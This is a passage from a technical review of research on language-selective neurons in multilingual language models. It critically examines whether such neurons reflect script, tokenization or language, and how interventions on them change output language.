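Hindi differs from English in vocabulary, grammar, script and the number of tokens a model needs for each word. A neuron that is active on Hindi and inactive on English could be responding to any of these differences, and the selection scores don't distinguish between them. This matters in practice because a neuron that detects Devanagari, the script of Hindi, will be inactive when people type Hindi in Latin letters, as they often do online.

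### Simpler things a neuron could detect

If Hindi is the only language in the sample that uses Devanagari, a neuron that is active on every token containing a Devanagari letter will have a LAPE close to zero. LAPE would therefore select it as specific to Hindi, as would average precision and the distribution-aware method. Adding Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, would show that the neuron responds to the script rather than to Hindi. No obvious second language shares a script with Greek, Thai or Korean, so the same check is harder to run for them.

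Other neurons detect only a few tokens. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for them in Meta's OPT models. A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the times those tokens appeared. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors, and most detected variants of a single word. One is active on "he", "him", "himself" and their capitalized forms.

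Voita and colleagues did not compare languages, but a neuron that detects "the" could easily be mistaken for an English-specific one. It is active in most English texts and hardly any others, so its average activation over a text identifies English well, and average precision would select it. LAPE would not, because "the" makes up only a few percent of English tokens, and in LLaMA-2 70B LAPE requires a neuron to be active on more than half of them.

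Tokenization is a third reason a neuron can look language-specific when it isn't. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) counted 1.3 tokens per English word with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and 7.5 per Hindi word with GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019. A neuron that is active on every token that continues a word would be active on 87% of tokens at 7.5 tokens per word (6.5/7.5), and on 23% at 1.3 (0.3/1.3). If one language in a sample of four has 7.5 tokens per word and the others have 1.3, LAPE is 1.17 out of a possible 1.39, so the neuron looks unselective. Average precision would again select it, because its average over a text is about 0.87 in the first language and 0.23 in the others, and these are easy to separate.

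Severe fragmentation can also produce false positives in LAPE. UTF-8 encodes each Devanagari letter as three bytes, of which the first is always the same and the second has only two possible values. If a tokenizer splits Hindi into single bytes, those three byte values make up roughly 60% of the tokens. A neuron that detects only those values would pass LAPE's activity threshold and get a very low entropy.

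*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) ran three tokenizers on the same samples and found that the rate of fallback to bytes depends on the vocabulary, not the language. A byte detector that looks like a Korean neuron in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) applied Qwen3's tokenizer to parallel texts in 111 languages and found that a language's script predicted fragmentation, measured as the number of tokens, better than the amount of data available for the language did. This complicates one result from *Language Arithmetics*, which attributes the high neuron counts for Tibetan, Hindi and Chinese to the complexity of their scripts but does not control for fragmentation.

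Script cannot explain every case, though. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies a neuron in the small model Pythia-70M that separates German from English, two languages with nearly the same alphabet. Used as a classifier, the neuron reached an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. Replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the model's loss on German text by more than 10%.

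This neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens, so token frequency explains part of what it does. It also enables neurons in later layers to complete common German three-token sequences. Quirke and colleagues tested these sequences after prompts of 20 common German tokens in random order, which suggests that the neuron needs German vocabulary but not German sentences. They also found that how accurately a neuron detects German is a poor guide to its importance. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on either language.

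### Romanizing and shuffling the text

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, changed the script while keeping the sentences the same. They romanized parallel sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese, English and Spanish, using a rule-based tool, once with diacritics and once without. They then ran LAPE separately on the native-script text and on each romanized version, in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The units they selected were either neurons or sparse autoencoder features (learned directions in activation space). They compared pairs of lists of units using Jaccard similarity, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

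Overlap between the native and romanized lists was mostly below 0.3, both for neurons and for features. Overlap between the romanized lists and the English list was close to zero. Only Spanish, which already uses the Latin script, had clearly higher overlap between its native and romanized lists. Different tokens would make the separation inevitable in the first layers, but it lasts well beyond them. In Llama-3.2-1B, neuron overlap peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16.

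Verma and colleagues conclude that the units are bound to script, but script alone cannot explain the results of their second romanization, which removes the diacritics. Both romanizations use the Latin script, yet their lists of units overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the list for the native script. Removing diacritics does change the tokens, so the units may depend more on particular tokens than on the writing system.

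The shuffling experiment scrambles word order but keeps the script and nearly all the tokens. The lists were far more stable under shuffling, with an average overlap of about 0.60, and often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sparse autoencoder features of several Latin-script languages were less stable than their neurons.

Some of that stability may be trivial. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program that splits sentences at spaces and shuffles the pieces would leave them almost unchanged, and Verma and colleagues do not mention a word segmenter in their description of the procedure. Korean and Russian do use spaces, so they are better evidence. Even for them, stability under shuffling does not distinguish a language detector from a token detector, because a shuffled Russian sentence still consists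 of Russian words.

### How much overlap to expect

Jaccard similarity makes partial agreement look small. For lists of equal length, a value of 0.60 means each list contains 75% of the other, 0.25 means 40%, and 0.11 means 20%. Two random lists that each hold 1% of a model's neurons would have a similarity of about 0.005. Verma and colleagues call the native and romanized sets "near-disjoint", but their average similarity in Llama-3.2-1B is 0.11, more than 20 times that chance value.

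The other end of the scale, the overlap expected when only the text sample changes, is harder to establish. LAPE uses two cutoffs, so a neuron can drop off the list because its activation probability fell from 0.52 to 0.51. A split-half baseline would measure this instability by running the selection on two halves of the same corpus and comparing the lists, but Verma and colleagues report none. The nearest substitute is Zhang and colleagues' 81% agreement between two sets of maths problems, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.68, although for a different model and a modified score. If that figure is roughly right, shuffling lowers the overlap by almost nothing beyond ordinary instability, while romanization lowers it much more. Thresholds alone are therefore unlikely to explain the low overlap.

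Verma and colleagues romanized all the languages at once, which alters what each language is compared with and could explain much more of the change in which neurons count as selective. For example, a neuron that is active on Latin letters is active only on English and Spanish when texts are in their native scripts, so it can count as selective for those two languages. When the texts are romanized, it is active on all eleven languages and drops off the list, even though its response to letters has not changed.

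For the same reason, the near-zero overlap with English is weak evidence for Verma and colleagues' conclusion that the model does not treat romanized text as English. If romanized Hindi, Russian and Korean all used the same neurons as English, those neurons would be active across all these languages and LAPE would exclude them, so the experiment could not have detected the overlap.

Romanizing text in a single language and directly comparing each neuron's activity on the original and romanized versions would avoid both problems. The overlap coefficient from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* would suit this comparison because it needs no cutoff.

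Verma and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to check whether the small models simply failed to understand romanized text. They had each model translate into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures how similar a translation is to a reference:

| Source language | Llama-3-8B, native script | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native script | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
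|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The models clearly understand romanized Russian, so a lack of understanding cannot explain the separate lists for Russian. It could still explain them for Japanese and Urdu. Average overlap also rose from 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, as the translations improved. Verma and colleagues describe the fragmentation as a "persistent architectural trait", but overlap more than doubled with model size and might keep rising in larger models.

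### Do script-independent neurons encode linguistic structure?

Neurons that are selected in both scripts might encode something more abstract than spelling. Verma and colleagues tested this with lang2vec, a database that describes languages by family, syntax and sound system. For each neuron, they fitted linear regressions on some languages to predict each property from the neuron's average activity on each language, then scored the predictions on the remaining languages.

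Neurons on both the native-script and romanized lists predicted these properties best, while neurons on only one list did worse. Shuffling produced no such pattern, since neurons that stayed on the list predicted about as well as those that didn't, and among sparse autoencoder features the stable ones did somewhat worse. Language family was predictable from early layers, but properties of the sound system became predictable mainly in late layers.

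The result for early layers is weak evidence of linguistic abstraction, because language family and script are correlated in samples like this. If Russian and Bulgarian are the only Slavic languages, a neuron that detects Cyrillic letters predicts "Slavic" perfectly. The advantage of neurons on both lists is harder to attribute to script, since a pure script detector would not stay on the list after romanization. But this evidence comes from few languages, and a regression does not show that the model uses the information.

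### What happens when the neurons change

Verma and colleagues tested which neurons matter for the model's output by intervening in all layers at once and measuring perplexity on 100 examples per language. They set the neurons from the shuffling experiment to zero and mean-patched those from the romanization experiment, replacing their activations with English averages on Hindi text and Hindi averages on English text. The table shows perplexity after the intervention divided by perplexity before it. Intervening on random sets of the same number of neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06.

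| Neurons selected on | Llama-3.2-1B, English | Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | Llama-3-8B, English | Llama-3-8B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and shuffled text | 1.12 | 2.79 | 0.93 | 4.35 |
| Normal text only | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Native and romanized text | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Native text only | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 7.74 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons most important to the model are those that stay selective when the surface of the text changes. This holds for word order in Hindi, where zeroing the neurons that stay selective when words are shuffled nearly tripled perplexity in the smaller model. But it does not hold for script. Replacing the neurons that stay selective when text is romanized changed perplexity by about 5%, while replacing those tied to the native script had by far the largest effects. The paper's appendix also contradicts the main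 conclusion, stating that representations not tied to script are not causally important.

Both experiments are better explained if the neurons tied to written form have the larger effect. Shuffling preserves the tokens, so the neurons that survive it are likely to be those that respond to tokens and script. Neurons selected only on native text are tied to script too. The errors also support this explanation. When Verma and colleagues zeroed the shuffling-resistant neurons, the models began to mix Devanagari and Latin letters inside single words, and in Gemma-2-2B the text otherwise remained fluent.

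Even this reading needs caution. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing the shuffling-resistant neurons did not raise perplexity in English or French. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the neurons that survive romanization more than doubled perplexity in Hindi (2.23). Replacing the script-bound neurons changed it less (0.68).

The measurements also show signs of trouble. The ratio of 0.31 means that perplexity fell by more than two thirds. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model switching from Hindi to English, which is easier for it to predict. That explanation works if they scored the model's own continuations, but on a fixed Hindi text a switch to English should make predictions worse. Their figures for English also imply a perplexity of around 2,350 for the unmodified 1B model, whereas models of this size normally score in the tens on ordinary English. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing random neurons produced ratios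 from 0.15 to 3.15, so an effect within that range means very little for that model.

The tiny p-values, computed across 100 examples, show only that the selected set differs from one random set. Testing whether it is unusual requires many random sets, preferably with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set.

### Languages with more than one script

Rule-based romanization produces spellings that a model may rarely have seen. Serbian avoids the problem, because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic every day and converting one into the other loses nothing. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the sparse autoencoder features active at the last token of Serbian and English sentences, in five sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The table gives average Jaccard similarities for 30 sets of sentences:

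| Sentences compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same sentence in both Serbian scripts | 0.58 |
| A sentence and its paraphrase, one Serbian script | 0.54 |
| A sentence and its paraphrase, different Serbian scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, one Serbian script | 0.31 |
| Unrelated sentences, different Serbian scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script therefore altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. Similarity between the two scripts grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

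This seems to contradict Verma and colleagues, but they count only the units that best separate languages. Karne counts every active feature, and most of those presumably concern the content of the sentence. A model could represent meaning similarly in both scripts while its most language-selective units depend on spelling.

The unrelated sentences are more informative about language selectivity. They share almost as many features across the two Serbian scripts as within one, and considerably more than Serbian shares with English. Latin-script Serbian is also barely closer to English than Cyrillic Serbian is. Some features therefore appear to respond to Serbian in either script. Another possible explanation is that the tokenizer splits Serbian more finely than English in both scripts. Karne checked that the two Serbian versions had similar numbers of tokens, but that does not rule out a difference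 from English. The experiment also involved no interventions. Running LAPE with Latin and Cyrillic Serbian treated as separate languages would be a useful next step.

Hindi and Urdu offer a similar but less exact test. They are largely mutually intelligible and share much of their vocabulary, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu the Arabic script. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) notes that romanization changes the script of both, so neither keeps the advantage of its familiar form. No study covered here has traced neurons across this pair, but *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) found Devanagari characters inside Urdu words written by DeepSeek, GPT and Qwen models. It also found Chinese and Russian words in Urdu text, nearly always with the right meaning for the context. Models therefore seem to choose a word and its script in partly separate steps.

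Experiments on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, support that separation. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) took a model's internal representation of a Hindi word, such as the one for "elephant", and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian. Inserting it in early and middle layers made the model produce the Italian for "elephant". This worked almost equally well whether the Hindi word was written in Devanagari or in Latin letters.

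Saji and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which token it would predict there. In six of seven languages, all but Chinese, pieces of the romanized word sometimes appeared in the last ten layers before the prediction changed to the native script. The effect is modest, with romanized pieces appearing in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word and up to about 20% for the last. Saji and colleagues suggest a link to fragmentation, possibly because a word split into many tokens leaves more steps at which a romanized piece can appear. They also warn that the logit lens is hard to read when a tokenizer splits letters into bytes.

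If models do pass through a Latin-like form, some late "Hindi neurons" might be converting it into Devanagari. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, that determine the output script. They used Hindi and Arabic in both their native scripts and the Latin spellings people actually use. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of five heads with those from a Devanagari version of the prompt. Doing this at every token switched the answer from Latin letters to Devanagari in all 70 test prompts, and doing it only at the first token switched it in 36%. Replacing the outputs of five random heads had no effect.

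Heads found with Hindi or Arabic also changed the script of most of the other languages tested, including Russian, Greek and Japanese. So a model can control the script of a text without changing its language, using components that are not specific to one language. Silencing the ten strongest heads switched only 20% of native-script answers to Latin, so other components also contribute. Gurgurov and colleagues did not test neurons, but they say that language-selective neurons may compute the signals these heads read. Ablating "Hindi neurons" could therefore disrupt Hindi itself or only the choice of Devanagari, and perplexity on Hindi text in Devanagari would rise in both cases.

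### Controls for a claim of language selectivity

Few studies control for tokenization statistically. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does, although it studies a direction in activation space rather than neurons. The direction, which represents the model's persona as an assistant, was weaker in languages with less web text. Averaging over many small tokens could have produced the same pattern, so the paper regressed the direction's strength on both tokenizer fertility (how finely the tokenizer splits a language) and each language's share of web text. The share of web text still predicted the direction's strength (p < 0.001), while fertility did not (p = 0.54).

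For neurons, none of the studies above combines all the controls that a sound claim would need:

1. A split-half baseline, to show how much the list changes when nothing but the sample of text does.
2. The same language in two scripts that people really use, such as Serbian or informally romanized Hindi. The other languages must stay as they are, or the comparison changes along with the script.
3. A count of the tokens behind each neuron's activity, as in Voita and colleagues' 95% test. If a few tokens account for nearly all of it, the neuron is a token detector.
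4. A comparison on tokens that two languages share. "Die" is an article in German and a verb in English, so a neuron that responds to German as such should be more active on it in a German sentence than in an English one.
5. A measure of fragmentation that works in every language. Tokens per word is undefined without spaces, but one can count the tokens in parallel sentences and check whether the neuron's activity follows that number.
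6. Interventions scored on fixed text in both scripts, with many random sets matched by layer. If removing "Hindi neurons" harms Hindi in Devanagari but not in Latin letters, they are neurons for writing Devanagari.

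## Neurons that encode a concept together with its language

A neuron that is active on "chien" and inactive on "dog" could be responding to French, to that one word, or to dogs when the text is in French. In the last case, it is a joint neuron, which encodes a meaning together with a language. LAPE would not find it, because it is inactive on nearly all French text and so fails the activity threshold. A search for neurons that respond to dogs in every language would also miss it.

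### The interaction test

Comparing two concepts in two languages can separate these possibilities. Let a(dog, fr) be a neuron's average activation on French sentences about dogs, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The interaction is

a(dog, fr) − a(dog, en) − a(car, fr) + a(car, en)

It measures how much more difference French makes for dogs than for cars. If concept and language contribute separately to the neuron's activity, French adds the same amount for both concepts and cancels out. Five invented neurons show the possible results:

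| Invented neuron | Dog, English | Dog, French | Car, English | Car, French | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog plus French | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint: dog in French | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Polysemantic: dog in French, car in English | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The "dog plus French" neuron is most active on dogs in French, even though it has zero interaction between concept and language. Strong activity on one combination is therefore weak evidence that a neuron encodes the two jointly.

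A high interaction doesn't prove a joint code either. The polysemantic neuron scores highest, although it only responds to two unrelated things. Testing more concepts and languages would help, but such neurons can be hard to recognize. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the second layer of Pythia-70M. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words that begin with "Schönhe", as in "Schönheit" (beauty). The neuron also activates on "prime factors" and many other unrelated phrases, so anyone who looked only at the German examples would wrongly conclude that it encodes beauty in German.

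Two other patterns can be mistaken for a joint code. A dog neuron with an activation of 2 in English and 1 in French has an interaction of −1, even though it responds to dogs in both languages. A neuron that detects only the token "chien" has an interaction of 1, the same as a joint neuron. Ruling out a token detector requires tests with other French words for dogs, such as "toutou", and with English sentences that quote "chien".

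### Sums that look like joint codes

A neuron can also respond jointly to two separate signals. Suppose its input is 1 for dogs plus 1 for French, minus a bias of 1.5. The input is then 0.5 for dogs in French, −0.5 when only one of the two is present, and −1.5 when neither is, as with cars in English. The interaction of these inputs is zero. But ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the neuron is active only on dogs in French, and the interaction of its outputs is 0.5. With SiLU, the interaction is 0.42.

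The output in this example is joint, since later layers receive a clear signal only when both conditions hold. This does not imply that the model had already stored "dog in French" as a single item in earlier layers. Measuring the interaction before and after the activation function would show where the combination happens. In a gated feed-forward block, the gate could also respond to French and the up map to dogs, which would make their product joint although neither factor is.

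Researchers can create the same appearance by applying their own cutoff. If they count a neuron as active only when its value is above 1.5, the "dog plus French" neuron in the table seems to respond only to dogs in French, even though the model passes on all of the neuron's values.

Real neurons receive sums of this kind. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small whose activity depends on the preceding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Several attention heads attend broadly to that text and together produce a roughly linear summary of it. The model adds this summary to its representation of the current word before applying the neuron's activation function.

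A model doesn't need joint neurons to write the right word. Suppose one signal adds 1 to the score of every word that means "big", and another does the same for every French word. "Grand" then scores 2, "big" and "petit" score 1 each, and "small" scores 0, so the model writes "grand" without a neuron for "big in French". The German neuron in Pythia-70M partly works this way, because it directly raises the probability of common German tokens. Whether models also use joint neurons is therefore an empirical question.

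### Context neurons in small models

Gurnee and colleagues call neurons that are active on most tokens in a certain kind of text, such as French or Python code, context neurons. To find them, they averaged each neuron's activation over whole passages and tested how well that average alone identified the type of text. They then recorded the activation on every token, which let them check that their French neuron did not respond only to, say, French nouns.

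The French neuron passed this check, so it mostly resembles the first row of the table. But it also activates on French names and other words strongly associated with France in non-French text, so some of its activity reflects content.

In Pythia-70M, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one context neuron to zero raised the model's loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was 0.2%. The importance of single neurons in tiny models is thus a poor guide to their importance in larger ones.

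Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a model can represent a combination of features without a dedicated neuron. They found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, which a model could combine with a soccer neuron to recognize a living female soccer player. Similarly, it could recognize "dog in French" from a dog neuron and a French neuron. It could also spread the combination over several polysemantic neurons. In one layer of Pythia-1B, no single neuron reliably detected the phrase "social security", but the sum of three separated it almost perfectly from everything else.

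The German neuron is part of such a combination and helps later layers complete common German three-token sequences. Quirke and colleagues mean-patched it and measured the damage twice, once with all later layers held at their original values and once with only the changes in those layers let through. For the sequences they chose, the damage came through the later layers. Those layers therefore depend on both content (the right tokens) and language (the German signal). But the sequences don't correspond to single neurons, so the joint code is spread over several.

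Removing the German signal more than doubled the loss on these 189 sequences, but raised it by just over 10% on German text in general. Quirke and colleagues chose the sequences because they depend heavily on the neuron, so the contrast makes such combinations look more common than they are.

The dependence also developed late. The model learned to predict the sequences early in training, at about the same time as the German neuron appeared, but at first it did so without using the neuron. It came to depend on the neuron gradually, and this did not improve its predictions. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the dependence keeps the sequence detectors from partly activating on text in other languages.

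*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) proposes that word meanings develop in the opposite order, with models first encoding "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately and later merging them into one concept. The two ideas are compatible, since a model could merge its representations of houses while tying its detectors of German phrases more closely to German.

The paper's method comes close to an interaction test. For each language, it uses average precision to score how well a neuron separates sentences that contain a concept from sentences that don't. When both sets of sentences are in Spanish, a neuron's overall preference for Spanish doesn't affect its score. A neuron that identifies houses well in Spanish but not in English is a candidate joint neuron. The paper then correlates the scores of all neurons between languages, which measures how much two languages share overall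 but does not identify the joint neurons.

### Antonyms in nine languages

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied concepts and languages in the same set of neurons. They used 54 prompts to ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages.

For each prompt, they estimated each neuron's contribution to the output by multiplying its activation by a gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the scores of the five most likely next tokens depend on the neuron, in a version of the model with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear ones. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score.

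They then measured how well each neuron's contribution identified the language of the prompt, the word in it, or the property the word describes, such as temperature. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a neuron's contribution is higher for a random prompt in the chosen category than for a random prompt outside it. A neuron scores 0.5 if its contribution carries no information about the category, 1 if it is always higher for prompts in the category, and 0 if it is always lower.

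Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language, and tens encoded the word or property. The table shows five with a perfect score of 1:

| Neuron | Automatic description, shortened | Category | Contribution inside the category | Contribution outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 4787 | Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes | Arabic | 9.42% | 0.01% |
| Layer 31, no. 742 | Hindi conjunctions and similar words | Hindi | 24.13% | 0.00% |
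| Layer 16, no. 1694 | The word "hot" and its variants | "hot" | 1.66% | 0.00% |
| Layer 14, no. 13885 | The temperature unit °C | Temperature | 1.04% | 0.00% |
| Layer 25, no. 7423 | Spanish "más" and Italian "più" (more) | "slow" | 10.55% | 0.05% |

The "hot" neuron contributed in all nine languages, as a concept neuron should. A language model wrote the neuron descriptions, and they can mislead. The description in the last row suggests a neuron for comparisons in two Romance languages, but the neuron contributed more to the "slow" prompt in each of the nine languages than to any prompt about another word.

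The Arabic neuron may encode a language together with its grammar, and Arora and colleagues suggest that such neurons may help produce particular parts of speech. But all six Arabic prompts ask the same kind of question, so the data can't show whether the neuron responds to Arabic in general or only to certain Arabic forms. Comparing its responses to Arabic texts with and without those forms would test this.

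Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that sets the output language and none that encodes antonyms in general. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, and changing a single neuron made it name the state instead in most cases. They did not run a similar intervention on the antonym neurons.

The analysis would also have missed any neuron that was purely joint. Suppose a neuron contributes to only one of the 54 prompts, the German prompt about "cold". It is active on one of the six German prompts, which gives an AUROC of 0.58 for German, and on one of the nine prompts about "cold", which gives 0.56. Both are well below the cutoff of 0.9. The paper uses a looser cutoff of 0.8 for its list of word neurons, but a neuron that contributes only to prompts about one word must still do so in at least six of the nine languages to reach it, which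 is why the list consists of widely shared neurons.

The same data could support a first search for joint neurons. Each neuron has a contribution for every combination of six words and nine languages. Subtracting the average effect of each word and each language leaves the interaction between them, mixed with noise. Separating the interaction from the noise would require several differently worded prompts for each combination. Repeating the analysis on activations would also be worthwhile, because a neuron that is equally active in two languages can still contribute more in one of them if later layers process its output differently.

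### The same task with learned features

The antonym task comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They examined the features of a cross-layer transcoder rather than the model's neurons. The transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks with only a few features active at a time.

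Much of the processing used the same features in all three languages. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. The circuits overlapped less, as only 10 of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the parts were separable by swapping one group of features at a time. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, also from English, made it give the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Swapping the early features that detect the language changed the answer's language but not its meaning. The synonym experiment used an unusually strong intervention, six times the features' normal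 activation, although the answer changed in every language at about four times normal.

Near the output, however, the researchers found features that combine a concept with a language, such as one for saying "big" in Chinese. Another feature raises the probability of words for "large" in Romance languages and lowers it in other languages, especially English. This is an interaction in the sense of the test above, because the effect on a word for "large" depends on the language, but it is measured on the feature's effect on the output rather than its activation.

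*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a more additive mechanism. It reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages form nearly identical representations across languages, followed by language-specific decoding in later layers. That decoding relies partly on a small number of language features in the final layers, which are active so often that they are unlikely to be tied to single concepts. The two mechanisms can coexist, since a model could use general language features for most words and joint features for some.

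This evidence doesn't establish that Claude has a neuron for "big in Chinese", because a transcoder feature can draw on many neurons. Some joint features may also be products of the transcoder's training, which rewards it for keeping few features active. If "big" and "Chinese" often occur together, using one joint feature can keep fewer features active than using two separate ones.

Lindsey and colleagues also measured the Jaccard similarity between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation. The similarity was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, later found that the similarity rises with the length of the text. They suggest that weak, spurious activations or features unrelated to meaning may dominate the measure, so it is a poor estimate of how many features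 are tied to one language.

### Changing concept and language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied the whole residual stream. They gave Llama 2 7B two translation tasks, such as "book" from German to Italian and "lemon" from French to Chinese. Then they copied its internal state from the first task into the second and recorded which word the model produced.

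What changed depended on where they copied the state. At the last token of the prompt, copying it in layers 12 to 16 made the model write the Italian word for "lemon", so the language changed and the concept stayed the same. At the last token of the word to be translated, copying it from an early layer onward made the model write the Chinese word for "book". This changed the concept and kept the language. (The model settles the output language before the concept in this task.)

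These results fit two explanations. The model might represent concepts and languages separately, or it might represent "book in German" as one item and have learned a procedure for translating German into Chinese. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages. The average keeps the concept part intact if the representation is a sum of a concept part and a language part, but it should be a confused mixture if the two are inseparable.

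The averaged state worked better than a state from a single prompt, including in other models such as Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. The model could also define the averaged concept, and these definitions matched dictionary definitions about as closely as those it wrote when given the word directly.

This is good evidence for a concept representation that languages share, but it doesn't rule out a joint part alongside it. Write the state for concept C in language ℓ as

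z(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ + z_Cℓ

where the last term is the interaction. Averaging over five languages leaves z_C unchanged. If the five interaction terms are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 45% as long (1/√5). A joint part could therefore be present in every single state and shrink in the average. That might even help to explain the improvement. When Dumas and colleagues averaged over different prompts with the languages fixed, the result did not improve, which suggests that the benefit comes from averaging away something that varies with language. It could be the language part, the joint part or both.

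The experiment also doesn't show what individual neurons do. A layer could have one joint neuron for each combination of dog or car with English or French. If the neuron for dogs in French adds z_dog + z_fr to the residual stream, and the other three do the same for their own combinations, the result is a perfect sum of concept and language, even though every neuron is joint. Neurons that respond only to concepts or only to languages could produce the same sum.

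Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts with close equivalents in every language tested. They mention "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as a case they did not study. Joint codes may be easier to find for words like this, because the concept seldom appears outside its own language and a model would gain little by representing the concept and the language separately.

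## Changing the output language by changing neurons

If a neuron signals French, setting it to its usual value on French text should push the model towards writing French. Reported success rates in such experiments range from zero to 100%, depending heavily on what counts as success and on whether the model has to switch from English to another language.

### Forcing neurons on

In 2024, Kojima and colleagues tried to change a model's output language using the 2,000 neurons that their ranking selects for each language. While the model generated text, they fixed each neuron's output at its median value on texts in the target language. They had the model write 100 passages from an empty prompt and identified the language of each with the program fastText.

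The method worked well in small multilingual models. Averaged over six languages, the share of passages in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM (564 million parameters) and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM (1.7 billion). In Llama-2 7B, whose training data is mostly English, it rose only from 15% to 36%, and for French it reached 7%.

fastText identifies a language but does not check whether the text makes sense. One of XGLM's "Spanish" passages is a list of South American countries, with Paraguay and Colombia several times over. Forcing more neurons produced more of the target language up to a point, somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 from each end of the ranking. Beyond that the text deteriorated and finally collapsed.

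Kojima and colleagues also asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming one. This time Llama-2 7B did best. On one set of 100 sentences, it wrote in the language of the forced neurons 58% to 77% of the time, up from at most 4%. BLOOM reached 56% for German but only 2% to 21% for the other languages, and it often repeated the English sentence or wrote something unrelated. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German neurons were forced.

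When the prompt named an output language, Llama-2 7B mostly used it, even when another language's neurons were forced. With a prompt asking for German, forcing the French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese neurons produced the corresponding language in at most 3% of outputs. The one exception was that forcing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese in 96% of outputs when the prompt asked for Japanese. Chinese and Japanese share more neurons in this model than any other pair of languages.

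### Adding to one language and silencing another

Tang and colleagues combined activation with deactivation. They asked LLaMA-2 70B a question in Spanish about time management, switched off its Spanish neurons and raised its Chinese neurons to their average activation on Chinese text. The model answered in fluent Chinese, apart from its first word, which was the English "Time". They published this as a single example, without a success rate.

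*Language Arithmetics* measured how often the combination works in Llama-3.1-8B. It used six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and tried to make the model answer each in a different language. For every neuron i of the target language, it adds the neuron's average activation bᵢ on that language to the current value aᵢ:

aᵢ ← aᵢ + bᵢ

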